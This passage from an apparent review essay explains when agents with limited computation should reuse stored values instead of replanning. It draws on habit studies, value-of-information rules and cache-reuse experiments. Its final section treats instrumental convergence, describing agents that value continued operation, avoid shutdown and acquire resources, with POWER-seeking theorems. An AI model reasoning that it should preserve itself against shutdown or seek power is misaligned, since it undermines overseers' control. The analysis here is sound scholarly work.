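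Shared errors also make q harder to estimate. In *Many Steps into One*, each solution that went stale produced about 1,350 wrong answers under the usual counters, compared with 38.5 under the better detector. Those 1,350 answers all reflect one change, so they provide little evidence of how often changes happen. Repeating a task doesn't help either if the stored item always gives the same answer, because a wrong answer repeats as consistently as a right one. Weber and Taneja's script reproduced its output in all 456 repeated runs, whereas three of the four language-model setups they compared it with were consistent on only 11 to 13 of 42 questions.

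Errors can spread further when an agent calculates some stored values from others. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) warns that a clearly bad action can then look best because it leads to a group of states whose values are all overestimated. A large gap in value between actions then no longer protects the agent.

### Held-over reasoning in robot control

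Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when a system acts on old computation. They show how much the loss depends on the test conditions, but they can't be used to estimate qL for an agent that stores the worth of resources, because neither system stores the values of goals.

In *PONDERPOUNCE*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller from two models. A large, slower model called Ponder condenses the history of the task into a list of numbers. A faster model called Pounce chooses movements using the latest list, the list's age and what the robot can see now. The researchers tested the controller on 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as picking up cubes that had lit up earlier.

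With a new list every second, the robot succeeded 60.83% of the time. Pounce was then given a new list only at the start and when Ponder predicted that the next subgoal had begun, and it kept using the old list in between. Success fell to 22.42% when Pounce received the list's true age, and to 1.83% when the age input always indicated 0.3 seconds, as if the list were fresh. An accurate age therefore prevented some failures, presumably because Pounce could rely less on an old list, but it couldn't replace the missing information.

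Part of the drop may have occurred because Pounce was trained with a new list every second. In a separate test on recorded tasks, its prediction error was 9.22 times as high with a list 4.3 seconds old as with one 0.3 seconds old. A version trained with a new list every four seconds was much less sensitive to staleness, with a ratio of 1.14, but its error with fresh lists was about twice as high (0.232 compared with 0.117).

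### A pilot that pointed the wrong way

*Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (Kang and Yoo, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that read the same question and each other's answers. A model computes intermediate results for every token it reads, and storing them for the next agent can save time. But those results depend on the preceding text, which differs between agents, so the reuse method has to estimate a correction.

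Kang and Yoo ran the same 300 school mathematics problems with full computation and with reuse. After 60 problems, reuse was ahead:

| Problems | Share of calls using stored results | Correct with full computation | Correct with reuse | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 53.7% | 80.0% | 81.7% | +1.7 |
| 61–120 | 62.5% | 88.3% | 80.0% | −8.3 |
| 121–180 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 85.0% | −5.0 |
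| 181–240 | 67.5% | 83.3% | 80.0% | −3.3 |
| 241–300 | 67.5% | 86.7% | 80.0% | −6.7 |
| All 300 | 63.8% | 85.7% | 81.3% | −4.3 |

Kang and Yoo explain that the store was still filling up during the first 60 problems, so the system reused stored values less. Less reuse can explain a smaller loss but hardly a gain, since reuse was only about a fifth lower than in the later blocks. The early lead was also only one problem, so luck probably contributed. A pilot needs to keep running well after the store has filled and include enough decision flips to measure.

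Reuse changed the outcome of 33 of the 300 problems, turning 23 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. The payoff equation should use the net loss of 13 problems, because some changes correct the planner's own mistakes. The loss also varied by task, from 13.7 points on mathematics when five agents kept fixed roles to no measurable loss on programming problems.

Recomputing part of each stored result improved accuracy, but choosing which calls should reuse stored results did not, because accuracy depended on how much the system reused in total. In the test with fixed roles, accuracy was 84.7% with full computation and 71.0% with reuse. It rose to 84.3% when the system recomputed about a fifth of the stored results, choosing those that received the most attention from the model as it began its answer. Recomputing a random fifth gave 78.9% on average. In a separate speed test, the model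 began its answer after 190 milliseconds with this partial recomputation, compared with 73 for plain reuse and 543 for full computation.

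## Deciding at the moment of choice whether to trust the stored value

When Kang and Yoo's agents recomputed about a fifth of their stored results, they regained nearly all the accuracy they had lost through reuse. The courier robot can similarly replan only on mornings when it has reason to doubt its stored value.

Suppose the stored value would mislead the robot on 30% of mornings, with an average loss of 400 per harmful flip, counting one late parcel as 100. That is above the limit of 24.5%, so always trusting the stored value loses 22 more per use than planning. Suppose also that half the parcel lists are short, and that the risk is 58% with a short list and 2% with a long one. Trusting the stored value then loses an average of 232 with a short list and 8 with a long one, compared with 100 for planning. If the robot plans only when the list is short, its average loss is (8 + 100)/2 =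 54, plus 2 for the lookup. This saves 44 per use compared with planning every time, so storing the value gives a net gain from the twelfth reuse.

An agent that can override its stored value therefore loses the smaller of c and qL in each situation, as long as it can estimate qL before it acts.

### The value of perfect information

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose a rule for making this estimate. They designed it to explain how animals switch between habit and planning, but any agent that stores values could use it.

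The agent stores a probability distribution for the value of each action instead of a single number. The mean is its best estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is. Before choosing, the agent asks how much it would gain from learning an action's true value. The answer is zero unless the true value would change its choice, which can happen in two ways:

- The action that looks best is really worse than the runner-up. The gain is the runner-up's stored value minus the true value.
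- An action that looks inferior is really better than the apparent best. The gain is the true value minus the stored value of the apparent best.

The agent doesn't know the true value, but its distribution gives the probability of each possibility. Averaging the gain over those possibilities gives the value of perfect information, or VPI:

VPI(a) = Σ P(true value of a) × gain

The cost of planning is again the reward the agent forgoes, also called the opportunity cost. Keramati and colleagues calculate it as the agent's average reward per unit of time, R̄, multiplied by the time that planning takes, τ. The agent keeps a running average of recent rewards to estimate R̄. It plans when

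VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

It makes this comparison separately for each action, so it may work out one value afresh and use the stored mean for the others.

Suppose the robot can charge first or deliver first. On 80% of mornings, charging first earns 400 more than delivering first, and on the other 20% it earns 400 less. If we count delivering first as 0, the stored value of charging first is 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 400 = 240, so the robot would charge first. On the 80% of mornings when that is the better choice, learning the true value wouldn't change the robot's choice. On the other 20%, the robot would deliver first instead and avoid losing 400. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 0.2 × 400 = 80.

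The robot earns 200 an hour on average, so it gives up 100 if it spends half an hour planning. That is more than the 80 that planning is worth, so the robot charges without planning. In a slack season, when it earns only 120 an hour, it gives up 60, and planning is worthwhile.

The VPI in this example equals the stale loss, since q is 20% and L is 400. The rule compares the same terms as the payoff equation, but uses the agent's estimate for one decision instead of an average over all decisions.

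If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a short formula replaces the averaging, which is why Keramati and colleagues can assume that the check takes much less time than planning. Let σ be the standard deviation of an action's value, and d the gap between that action and its closest rival divided by σ. Then

VPI = σ × [φ(d) − d × Φ(−d)]

where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Φ(−d) is the probability of a result more than d standard deviations below the mean. With a σ of 400, the VPI is 33 when the gap is 400 and 115 when it is 100. The same uncertainty therefore justifies planning when two actions look almost equally good, but not when one is clearly ahead.

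### When planning also makes mistakes

The rule assumes that planning always reveals the true value. Suppose the robot's planning identifies the type of morning correctly only 90% of the time. Planning then prevents 90% of the losses on the 20% of mornings when charging is a mistake, which saves 72 per morning, averaged over all mornings. But on the 80% of mornings when charging is right, the robot wrongly decides not to charge 10% of the time, which loses 32 on the same average. The net benefit is 40, half the VPI. In the slack season, a robot following the rule would still plan, giving up 60 to gain 40. If planning were right only 80% of the time, the net benefit would be zero.

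The error is worst at the start of a new task. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's stored values are then very uncertain, so the VPI is high, but its model of the world may be just as poor. In that case, planning wastes time the agent could have spent trying things out. They argue that this phase is short, and that the agent often knows a good deal in advance because it can see its surroundings or has received instructions.

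The rule is also unaffected by anything that changes only the planner's accuracy. A much better map makes planning more useful to the robot, but the VPI stays the same because it depends only on the stored values. Keramati and colleagues suggest testing this with rats in a maze, by making their knowledge of the food's location less reliable without giving them new practice at the choice itself. If the rule is right, the rats should plan as much as before.

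### Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

The classic evidence that animals rely on stored values comes from outcome devaluation experiments, on which Weber and Taneja model their proposed test for scripts. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then make the food unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, they return the lever and count how often the rat presses it. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat can't learn from it that pressing leads to something it now dislikes. A rat that works out what pressing leads to should press less, but one that relies on a stored value should keep pressing.

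Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed the lever much less after devaluation, while heavily trained rats pressed it about as often as before. Later studies replicated this effect of training.

Keramati and colleagues applied their rule to a simulated rat that earned a reward of 1 for pressing the lever and then checking the food tray. Devaluation changed the reward to −1. After 40 training trials, the VPI was still high enough for the rule to favor planning, so the simulated rat was still planning when the food lost its value. Its chance of pressing fell at once to 50%, the same as for the other available action. With longer training, the stored values of the two actions moved apart and became more certain, and planning stopped after about 100 trials. After 240 training trials, the simulated rat kept pressing despite devaluation.

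The agent eventually changed its behaviour. Since the test brought no rewards, the average reward rate fell towards zero, so the agent gave up less reward by spending time planning. The stored value of pressing also fell, which brought it closer to the value of the other action and raised the VPI. The agent then resumed planning.

Other explanations also fit this pattern. In the 2005 model by Daw and colleagues, the brain uses either the stored value or the estimate from planning, whichever is less uncertain, and stored values become more certain with practice. But that model computes both estimates every time, so it can't explain why decisions get faster. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look back and forth between the paths, but do this much less after long training. That fits a rule under which they stop planning.

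In one two-lever experiment, rats could press one lever for food pellets and the other for sugar solution, which they liked equally. Even after long training, they immediately pressed less for whichever reward had lost its value. The 2011 rule explains this because the VPI stays high when two actions have nearly equal values. It also predicts that the rats would form a habit if one reward were clearly better, whereas the 2005 model predicts that they would keep planning. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested these predictions.

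The rule fits some other data less well. It correctly predicts that people take longer to respond when they have more options, and that practice removes the difference. But it predicts that response time rises in proportion to the number of options, while in experiments it rises with the logarithm of that number.

### People plan more when planning earns more

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested whether people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. On each trial, participants saw one of two pairs of spaceships and chose a ship from that pair. The two ships in a pair flew to different planets, where participants collected points, and both pairs served the same two planets. The number of points on each planet drifted over time.

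This design separates planning from the use of stored values. Suppose someone has just found a lot of points on the red planet. If they plan, they will go back there from either pair. If they rely on stored values, they will repeat their choice when they see the same pair again, but they have learned nothing about the other pair.

On some trials, chosen at random, the points were worth five times as much, and people planned more on those trials. To test whether people simply think harder whenever the stakes are high, the researchers also raised the stakes in an older version of the task, where planning earns little extra. In that version, each spaceship reaches its usual planet only 70% of the time, and the chance of a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%. Kool and colleagues report in their review that the correlation between how much people planned and how much they earned was 0.10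 in the older task and 0.55 in the newer one. Raising the stakes in the older task did not make people plan more.

Kool and colleagues argue that rules based on uncertainty about stored values can't readily explain these results. The 2011 rule can explain part of them. If people scale their stored values by the announced stakes, a fivefold reward multiplies the VPI by five but doesn't change the average reward rate, which covers all trials. But the rule would then predict more planning in both versions of the task, because it assumes that planning always finds the true values. The results from the older task suggest that people also consider how much planning helps.

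Kool and colleagues also object that calculating the VPI itself takes computation, so the agent would first have to decide whether to calculate it, and so on without end. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest that the brain avoids this by using two rough measures, the average reward rate and controllability. Controllability is how much better the best action is than a typical one. The benefit of thinking is then roughly controllability minus average reward. People should therefore think harder when a particular choice matters a lot, but less when rewards are plentiful everywhere, because their time is then worth more.

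Kool and colleagues propose a different shortcut, in which the brain learns from experience how much reward planning and habit each bring in each kind of task, and subtracts a fixed penalty from the estimate for planning. Deciding whether to plan then takes only a lookup. But these estimates are themselves stored values and can become outdated. Someone who has learned that planning doesn't help in a certain task may keep relying on habit after the task changes.

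### People plan less when planning is harder

The comparison also depends on the difficulty of planning, which Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) varied in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*. On simple trials, participants chose one of three spaceships, each going to a different planet. On harder trials, they first chose a space station, which determined the two spaceships they could choose from next, so they had to think two steps ahead to reach the best planet.

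The researchers estimated a planning weight from people's choices, where 0 means relying entirely on stored values and 1 means relying entirely on planning. They ran four experiments with about 100 people in each:

| Time per choice | Does planning earn more? | Weight on simple trials | Weight at the start of harder trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | Yes | 0.82 | 0.69 |
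| 2 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 10 seconds | No | 0.61 | 0.50 |

People planned less at the start of harder trials in all four experiments. To test whether they were unable to plan that far ahead, both 10-second experiments included occasional trials with a prize of 200 points on one planet and nothing on the others. Normal trials paid at most 9 points. Even people who found the prize every time planned less on normal harder trials. These people could plan two steps ahead when the reward was large enough, but often chose not to.

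The bottom half of the table shows that people are only partly sensitive to the benefits of planning. With 10 seconds per choice, they planned less when planning earned nothing extra, but even then they gave it a weight of 0.5 or more.

### Planning part of the way

Like a chess program, an agent can also plan a few steps and use a stored value for the rest. If it looks two steps ahead, the value of a plan is

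r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards it expects from those steps, V is the stored value of the state it would reach, and γ is the discount factor.

*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people do this. Participants made two choices in a row, which led to one of four end states. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time. Only one end state held a reward at a time, and the reward moved about every five trials.

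People's choices after an unusual result showed how far they had planned. Suppose the first choice had its usual result, the second had its unusual one, and the participant found the reward. Someone who plans both steps will change their first choice, because the other option usually leads to the place where the reward is. Someone who plans one step will repeat their first choice to reach the same middle state. If instead the first choice had the unusual result, a one-step planner will change that choice to get back to the middle state, whereas someone who relies only on stored values will repeat what they did before.

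Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In the model that best explained each group's first choices, people mixed full planning with one-step planning, which uses stored values for everything beyond the first step. Neither group relied on stored values alone for the first choice. The 0.7-second group made more use of one-step planning, but with such small groups, some of the evidence was mixed. In a direct comparison of choices, the 0.7-second group showed more one-step planning after rewarded trials but not after unrewarded ones.

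The VPI can also help an agent decide how far to plan. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) applies a similar test to every step of a search. The agent estimates how much it would gain, on average, from looking one step further along each path. It extends the path with the largest expected gain and stops when that gain is too small to justify the extra computation. Each extra step makes the plan less dependent on the stored value. If γ is 0.9, an error of 100 in the stored value shifts the plan's value by 81 after two steps and by about 73 after three.

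Sezener and colleagues say that the 2011 rule is optimal only under very strong assumptions, because it treats planning as a search of unlimited depth. In their version, planning becomes gradually shallower with practice instead of switching off. Like people, their simulated agent also tended to ignore paths that began with a large loss, because further thought was unlikely to show that those paths were the best choice.

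### Storing a whole plan

An agent can also store how confident it is in a whole plan. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, gave this ability to an agent based on active inference. In this theory, an agent scores each sequence of actions, called a policy, by how closely it expects the results to match its preferences and how much uncertainty the policy would resolve. It then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to choose a policy. Their agent stored these probabilities for each situation. If one policy had a probability above 0.9, the agent followed it without recalculating the scores.

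They tested three versions in a simulated maze with four possible reward sites. The reward was at one site for 20 trials and then moved to another. The simplest version checked its stored probabilities before each trial and assumed the reward was where it had last believed it to be. It began to act from habit around the fifth trial. When the reward moved, it kept going to the old site for a few trials, until the missing rewards made it uncertain where the reward was. It then returned to planning and had formed a new habit by about trial 30.

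The simplest version was also the fastest, at 5.4 milliseconds per trial. But if a signal at the start of a trial showed that the reward had moved, the agent would ignore it and follow its old plan. The second version avoided this problem by first working out the agent's current situation, and took 6.0 milliseconds. The third version looked further ahead until it found a stored probability above the threshold, and took 8.3 milliseconds.

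A fixed threshold of 0.9 doesn't change with the size of the loss from a mistake. If we treat the probability as the agent's confidence that the policy is right, the agent accepts up to a 10% chance of error. A 10% chance of losing 400 is an expected loss of 40, which is less than the 100 the robot loses by planning. A 10% chance of losing 40,000 is an expected loss of 4,000, but the agent still won't plan, although it would under the 2011 rule.

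### Choosing which values to refresh

All these checks happen when the agent has to act, but an agent with spare time can also update its stored values beforehand. Kool and colleagues describe Dyna, a method Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, in which an agent uses its model of the world to simulate experiences and learns from them as if they were real. It can later act quickly without relying on old values.

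The agent still has to decide what to simulate. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for this, which Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, explain and extend. The priority of each update is

priority = gain × need

Gain is how much the update would improve the agent's choices in a particular state. Need is how often the agent expects to be in that state, with later visits counting for less. The agent carries out the update with the highest priority and stops when no remaining update is worth the time.

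The courier robot might have three values to consider:

| Stored value | Gain per visit | Need (visits) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging in the morning | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Route across the river | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Route in heavy snow | 500 | 0.2 | 100 |

The robot should update the river route first, although it uses the charging value more often and the snow route has more room for improvement. If an update must gain more than 150 to be worthwhile, the robot should also update the charging value but not the snow route. The refresh rule in the previous section determines how often to recalculate a single value, while this rule determines which value to recalculate next. The robot can't know the exact gain until it has done the update, so it has to estimate it.

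Mattar and Daw meant the rule to explain replay, in which brain cells that represent places become active in sequence while an animal rests, as if it were running a route. According to *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations of previous navigation*, need is higher for places just ahead of the animal, and gain is higher for places just behind it after a surprise. The rule therefore predicts mostly forward replay before a run and backward replay after one. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied people and found more replay of possible routes before a choice when planning was more useful, and more replay after the choice of routes that people had recently visited less often. They interpret the replay after the choice as a way to preserve memories, so replay may have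 purposes other than improving the next choice.

The original rule assumes that the agent knows its environment completely. Antonov and Dayan give the example of two slot machines. One pays out 51% of the time, and the other is untested, with the agent's best guess being 50%. If the agent treats that guess as certain, its updates favour the first machine. But the untested machine might turn out to be much better, and the agent could then keep using it. Antonov and Dayan's version includes the value of finding out how good the untested machine is, so its updates favour trying it.

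### Confidence that outlasts the facts

All the checks described so far depend on the agent's own uncertainty, which shrinks with repetition. Suppose the courier robot finds that charging first earns 400 more than delivering first on average, but the result varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 1,000. After N mornings, its uncertainty about the average is 1,000/√N, and the formula for the VPI gives:

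| Mornings of experience | Uncertainty (σ) | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 230 |
| 4 | 500 | 60 |
| 25 | 200 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | less than 0.001 |

Since planning costs 100, the robot has stopped planning by the fourth morning. Suppose that after 100 mornings the city installs a fast charger halfway along the route, so charging first now earns 400 less than delivering first. The VPI is still less than 0.001, because the robot treats its stored value as certain.

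Even if the robot could see what it lost each morning, its average would take about another 100 mornings to fall to zero, by which time it would have lost around 40,000. It would not start planning again before then. When the two actions finally look equal, its uncertainty is only 71 and the VPI is 28, which is less than the value of half an hour of its time. That half hour is still worth about 80 because the robot still delivers most of its parcels. The simulated rat returned to planning because its rewards had stopped, so it lost almost nothing by taking time to plan.

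Keramati and colleagues' model partly avoids this problem by forgetting old experiences, which keeps its uncertainty from shrinking to zero. If the robot counted only its last ten mornings, its uncertainty would stay at about 316, and it would start planning again after about five bad mornings. But it would also be more likely to doubt a stored value that was still correct. Even with forgetting, the agent in Keramati and colleagues' simulations needs several trials to become uncertain enough to plan after the rewards switch without warning.

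How quickly an agent should forget depends on how often it expects the world to change, and long experience of a stable world can distort that expectation. Maisto and colleagues suggest this may be why heavily trained animals are so inflexible. An animal that has always worked in the same conditions may come to believe that they almost never change and ignore signs that they have. An agent can guard against this by refreshing its stored values on a schedule, even when it is confident in them.

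## Why resources, information and continued operation usually pass the test

The new fast charger made charging before setting out a mistake for the courier robot, but the robot still needed power. Nearly every job it could be given takes power, so a charged battery tends to stay useful even when its exact value changes. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would seek certain broadly useful things, such as resources and protection from harm, unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called such things convergent because they make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Resources, information and continued operation are all convergent in this sense.

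*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It won't win any more games if somebody unplugs it, so it also has a reason to prevent that.

Both arguments are about what an agent would conclude if it worked out the consequences of its goal. An agent with limited computation also has to decide whether to store that conclusion. The payoff equation suggests that it usually should, mainly because a stored value can be much too high or too low without changing what the agent does.

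### The right sign with the wrong size

Suppose the courier robot has five equally common kinds of day. A charged battery is worth +10, +40, +5, +80 and −3 on them, measured in hundredths of a late parcel avoided, net of the delay that charging causes. The robot stores the average, 132/5 = 26.4.

That number is never right, and its average error of about 27 is larger than the number itself. But the robot needs only the sign to decide whether to charge. The stored value is positive, so the robot charges, which is correct on the first four kinds of day and loses 3 on the fifth. The average loss is therefore 3/5 = 0.6 per use, while storing the value saves 98 per use in planning. In the payoff equation, q is 20%, L is 3 and the net saving is 97.4, so storing the value is worthwhile from the sixth reuse.

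However, the stakes in this example are too low for planning to be worthwhile anyway, since even a robot that never charged would lose only 27 per use. The sign matters more if we multiply the five numbers by 100, so that they count whole parcels. The stored value is then off by about 27 parcels on average, but the robot still loses only 0.6 of a parcel per use, or 60 in the original unit, which is less than the 98 it saves. A robot that never charged would now lose 2,700 per use.

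Whether a stored value is safe depends on how far and how often the subgoal's worth falls below zero, which the average alone doesn't show. If the fourth kind of day were worth +82 parcels and the fifth −5, the average would still be 26.4 parcels, but the loss would be 100 per use and storing the value would no longer be worthwhile.

If the worth varies from task to task along a bell curve, the formula for the value of perfect information gives the average loss from always following the sign of the mean. With a standard deviation of 1,000, or ten parcels, the results are:

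| Average worth of the subgoal | Tasks where the sign is wrong | Average loss per use | Net saving per reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 399 | −301 |
| 500 | 31% | 198 | −100 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 83 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 8.5 | 89.5 |

A typical error is the same size in every row. Storing becomes worthwhile as the average moves away from zero, because fewer errors then change the decision and those that do are smaller.

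### Resources

General resources often recur as subgoals because many tasks use them. A spare wheel helps the robot only on days when it has a puncture, whereas money could pay for a wheel, a map or a repair. Omohundro also points out that an agent that acquires a resource sooner can use it for longer.

Storing a resource's value can also save a lot of planning, since working out exactly what the resource is worth may require working out most of a plan. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how an agent with limited computation benefits from building a resource through the later decisions it supports. It also counts the computation the agent uses to choose what to build and keep.

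How often the stored value leads to the wrong action depends mostly on what the agent gives up to get the resource. If it gives up nothing, having the resource should not make it worse off, because it can leave the resource unused. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. The model divides the world into regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines what it can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks the strategy with the highest utility, which is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

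The model covers regions whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that together produce something new and return all the resources they used. For example, solar panels take energy to build but later generate that much energy. A "free lunch" needs no initial resources.

They prove that if a cheap lunch in such a region is compatible with an optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy takes resources from that region, though the agent might do equally well without them. They also prove that if the resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

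A third theorem allows the agent to care somewhat about the region itself. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 50 elsewhere without the region's resources and 58 with them. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 5, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because the gain of 8 outweighs any possible loss. If the state of the region can change its utility by 10, the theorem doesn't determine whether an optimal strategy takes them.

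Their example is a world made of bits, each set to 0, 1 or X, where X means spent. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently becomes an X, and it can use a unit of energy to switch another bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but doesn't care about one of the regions. Suppose that region has four unspent bits and the only other region reads 0000. The agent will burn all four bits to turn 0000 into 1111. In general, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, spent or unspent, the agent burns all, or all but one, of the neglected region's unspent bits. In a region it does care about, the agent still leaves at most one 0, burning the rest or turning them into 1s.

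These theorems establish the sign of a resource's value but not its size, and a stored value is useful in just such cases. They establish less about resources when the agent can't recover what it used to acquire them. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent agent that gains the resources of many star systems by building just one self-copying space probe. But he adds that agents without such technology may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth what they would have to use up.

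The model also gives the agent its best strategy without counting the computation needed to find it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say it is therefore not suited to predicting when a particular bounded agent would start to seek resources. They suggest that a version for bounded agents might reveal further convergent means, such as computing power and answers to problems that take a lot of computation.

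### Information

Free information, like perfect information, is worth nothing if it will never affect a decision, and Bostrom notes that its value can't be negative. The agent can ignore information it doesn't need, as it can with resources, so only what the agent gives up to get the information can make its net value negative.

The courier robot's street map affects every round, so the robot often needs the value of keeping it current. Working out that value afresh would take a lot of planning. If an update might show that one of four roads is closed, or that none is, the robot would have to plan its day once for each of the five possibilities and once more without the update. That is six half-hours of planning, or 600. Few agents would do all of it, and storing the value saves only the planning they would have done. We can keep the earlier figure of 98 for that saving.

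Most updates don't change the plan, however. Suppose an update takes three minutes, which reduces the value of the robot's round by 10. On nine mornings in ten, the round follows streets where no closure could change the plan, so the update loses 10. On the other morning, it gains an average of 200 after subtracting the 10 for the delay. On average, an update is worth 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the robot stores a positive value and always updates. If it planned instead, it would skip the update on 90% of mornings, but using the stored value loses only 9 per use on average.

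So information can pass the test even when the sign of its stored value is usually wrong, as long as each mistake wastes very little time. "Check the map" can pass this way because it takes only three minutes. "Learn everything about the city" would not, because it would take much longer and most of what the robot learned would never affect a delivery. Bostrom likewise sees no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge it can't use.

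### Continued operation

An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it keeps operating. As Bostrom observes, this gives the agent a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't care about its own survival. If the courier robot has 250 days of work left and delivers 20 parcels a day, shutting down for good today would mean 5,000 fewer deliveries.

The robot can often use a stored value for staying in operation, even though it may rarely have to choose between staying on and shutting down, because the same value applies to every action that might destroy it, such as crossing a busy road. Storing the value also saves a lot of planning, because the exact worth of staying in operation depends on what happens in all the remaining weeks.

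The sign of the value is usually clear, because one day's delay or expense is small compared with all the work that remains. But to weigh a risk, the robot also needs to know the value's size. Suppose a shortcut would save one parcel but might destroy the robot. With 5,000 parcels still to deliver, the risk is worth taking only if the chance of destruction is below 1 in 5,000. If the robot had stored a value of 500 parcels, it would accept a risk of nearly 1 in 500 and lose almost ten parcels on average to save one. The correct value also falls each day as less work remains.

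Continued operation is therefore a safer value to store for yes-or-no choices than for choices about risk. It also matters less for some agents. Bostrom notes that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but no better than even odds that an agent will choose what promotes its own survival.

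### POWER as an average over goals

All three convergent means leave an agent able to do more. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure this ability with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is a state and R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. The formula averages over many reward functions, weighting each by its probability. For each one, V*(s, γ) is the total reward an agent would collect from s onward if it acted perfectly, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step.

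Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A robot that has shut down for good can reach only one state, and the average reward there is 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot that can drive to either of two parking places and stay there will choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With nine parking places, its POWER would be 9/10.

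POWER is close to a stored value averaged over tasks. If each reward function is a task, POWER is the average reward per step that the agent could earn from a given state. The POWER of having a charged battery minus the POWER of having a flat one is the average worth of a charged battery, the same kind of number as the robot's 26.4.

But POWER assumes that the agent acts perfectly for every reward function and needs no computation to do so. Such an agent would never need to store a value. Turner and colleagues partly address this with a second version, which replaces perfect behaviour with what the agent would actually do for each reward function. In their example, the agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two end states, or right, where there are three. The number of actions available on the right has ten billion zeros, and almost all of those actions lead to the same end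 state. Only one action leads to each of the other two.

With the same random rewards as before, a perfect agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that will never find the two hidden actions has 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, so it should store a higher value for the left. The second calculation is a better guide to what a bounded agent should store, although it still leaves out the computation that planning takes.

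### What the POWER theorems prove

Turner and colleagues also prove that, in certain environments, an action that keeps more options open is the best one for most reward functions. By "most" they mean that, across all the ways of rearranging any given reward function's rewards among the states, the action is better than the alternative at least as often as it is worse.

Their first main result requires a symmetry. Suppose the robot can go left or right, and swapping certain pairs of states would turn every future available on the left into one available on the right. The right then contains a copy of the left, and perhaps more. If an arrangement of rewards makes left better, swapping the rewards of those paired states makes right better. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so right is better under at least as many arrangements as left. The theorem also requires that the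 robot can reach the states on either side only by making this choice. It then holds however much the robot cares about the future. Under similar conditions, going right also tends to lead to more POWER.

Exact copies are rare in real environments, so Turner and colleagues prove a second result with a weaker requirement. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the states these agents end up in or keep cycling through affect that average, so the symmetry has to hold only between those long-run outcomes. If one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes, agents tend to end up in the larger set.

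Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave. Suppose a robot can end up in any one of ten places, one of which is permanent shutdown, and each has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning those rewards to the places, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one-tenth, so the robot should avoid it in the rest. In Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive, so an agent that maximises average reward tends to avoid dying immediately, even if its reward has nothing to do with the game's usual score.

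The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will also tend to accumulate resources, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Counting every arrangement of rewards equally is also an assumption, since designers choose rewards for a purpose. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither these theorems nor the informal arguments establish a strong enough claim to support fears of catastrophe.

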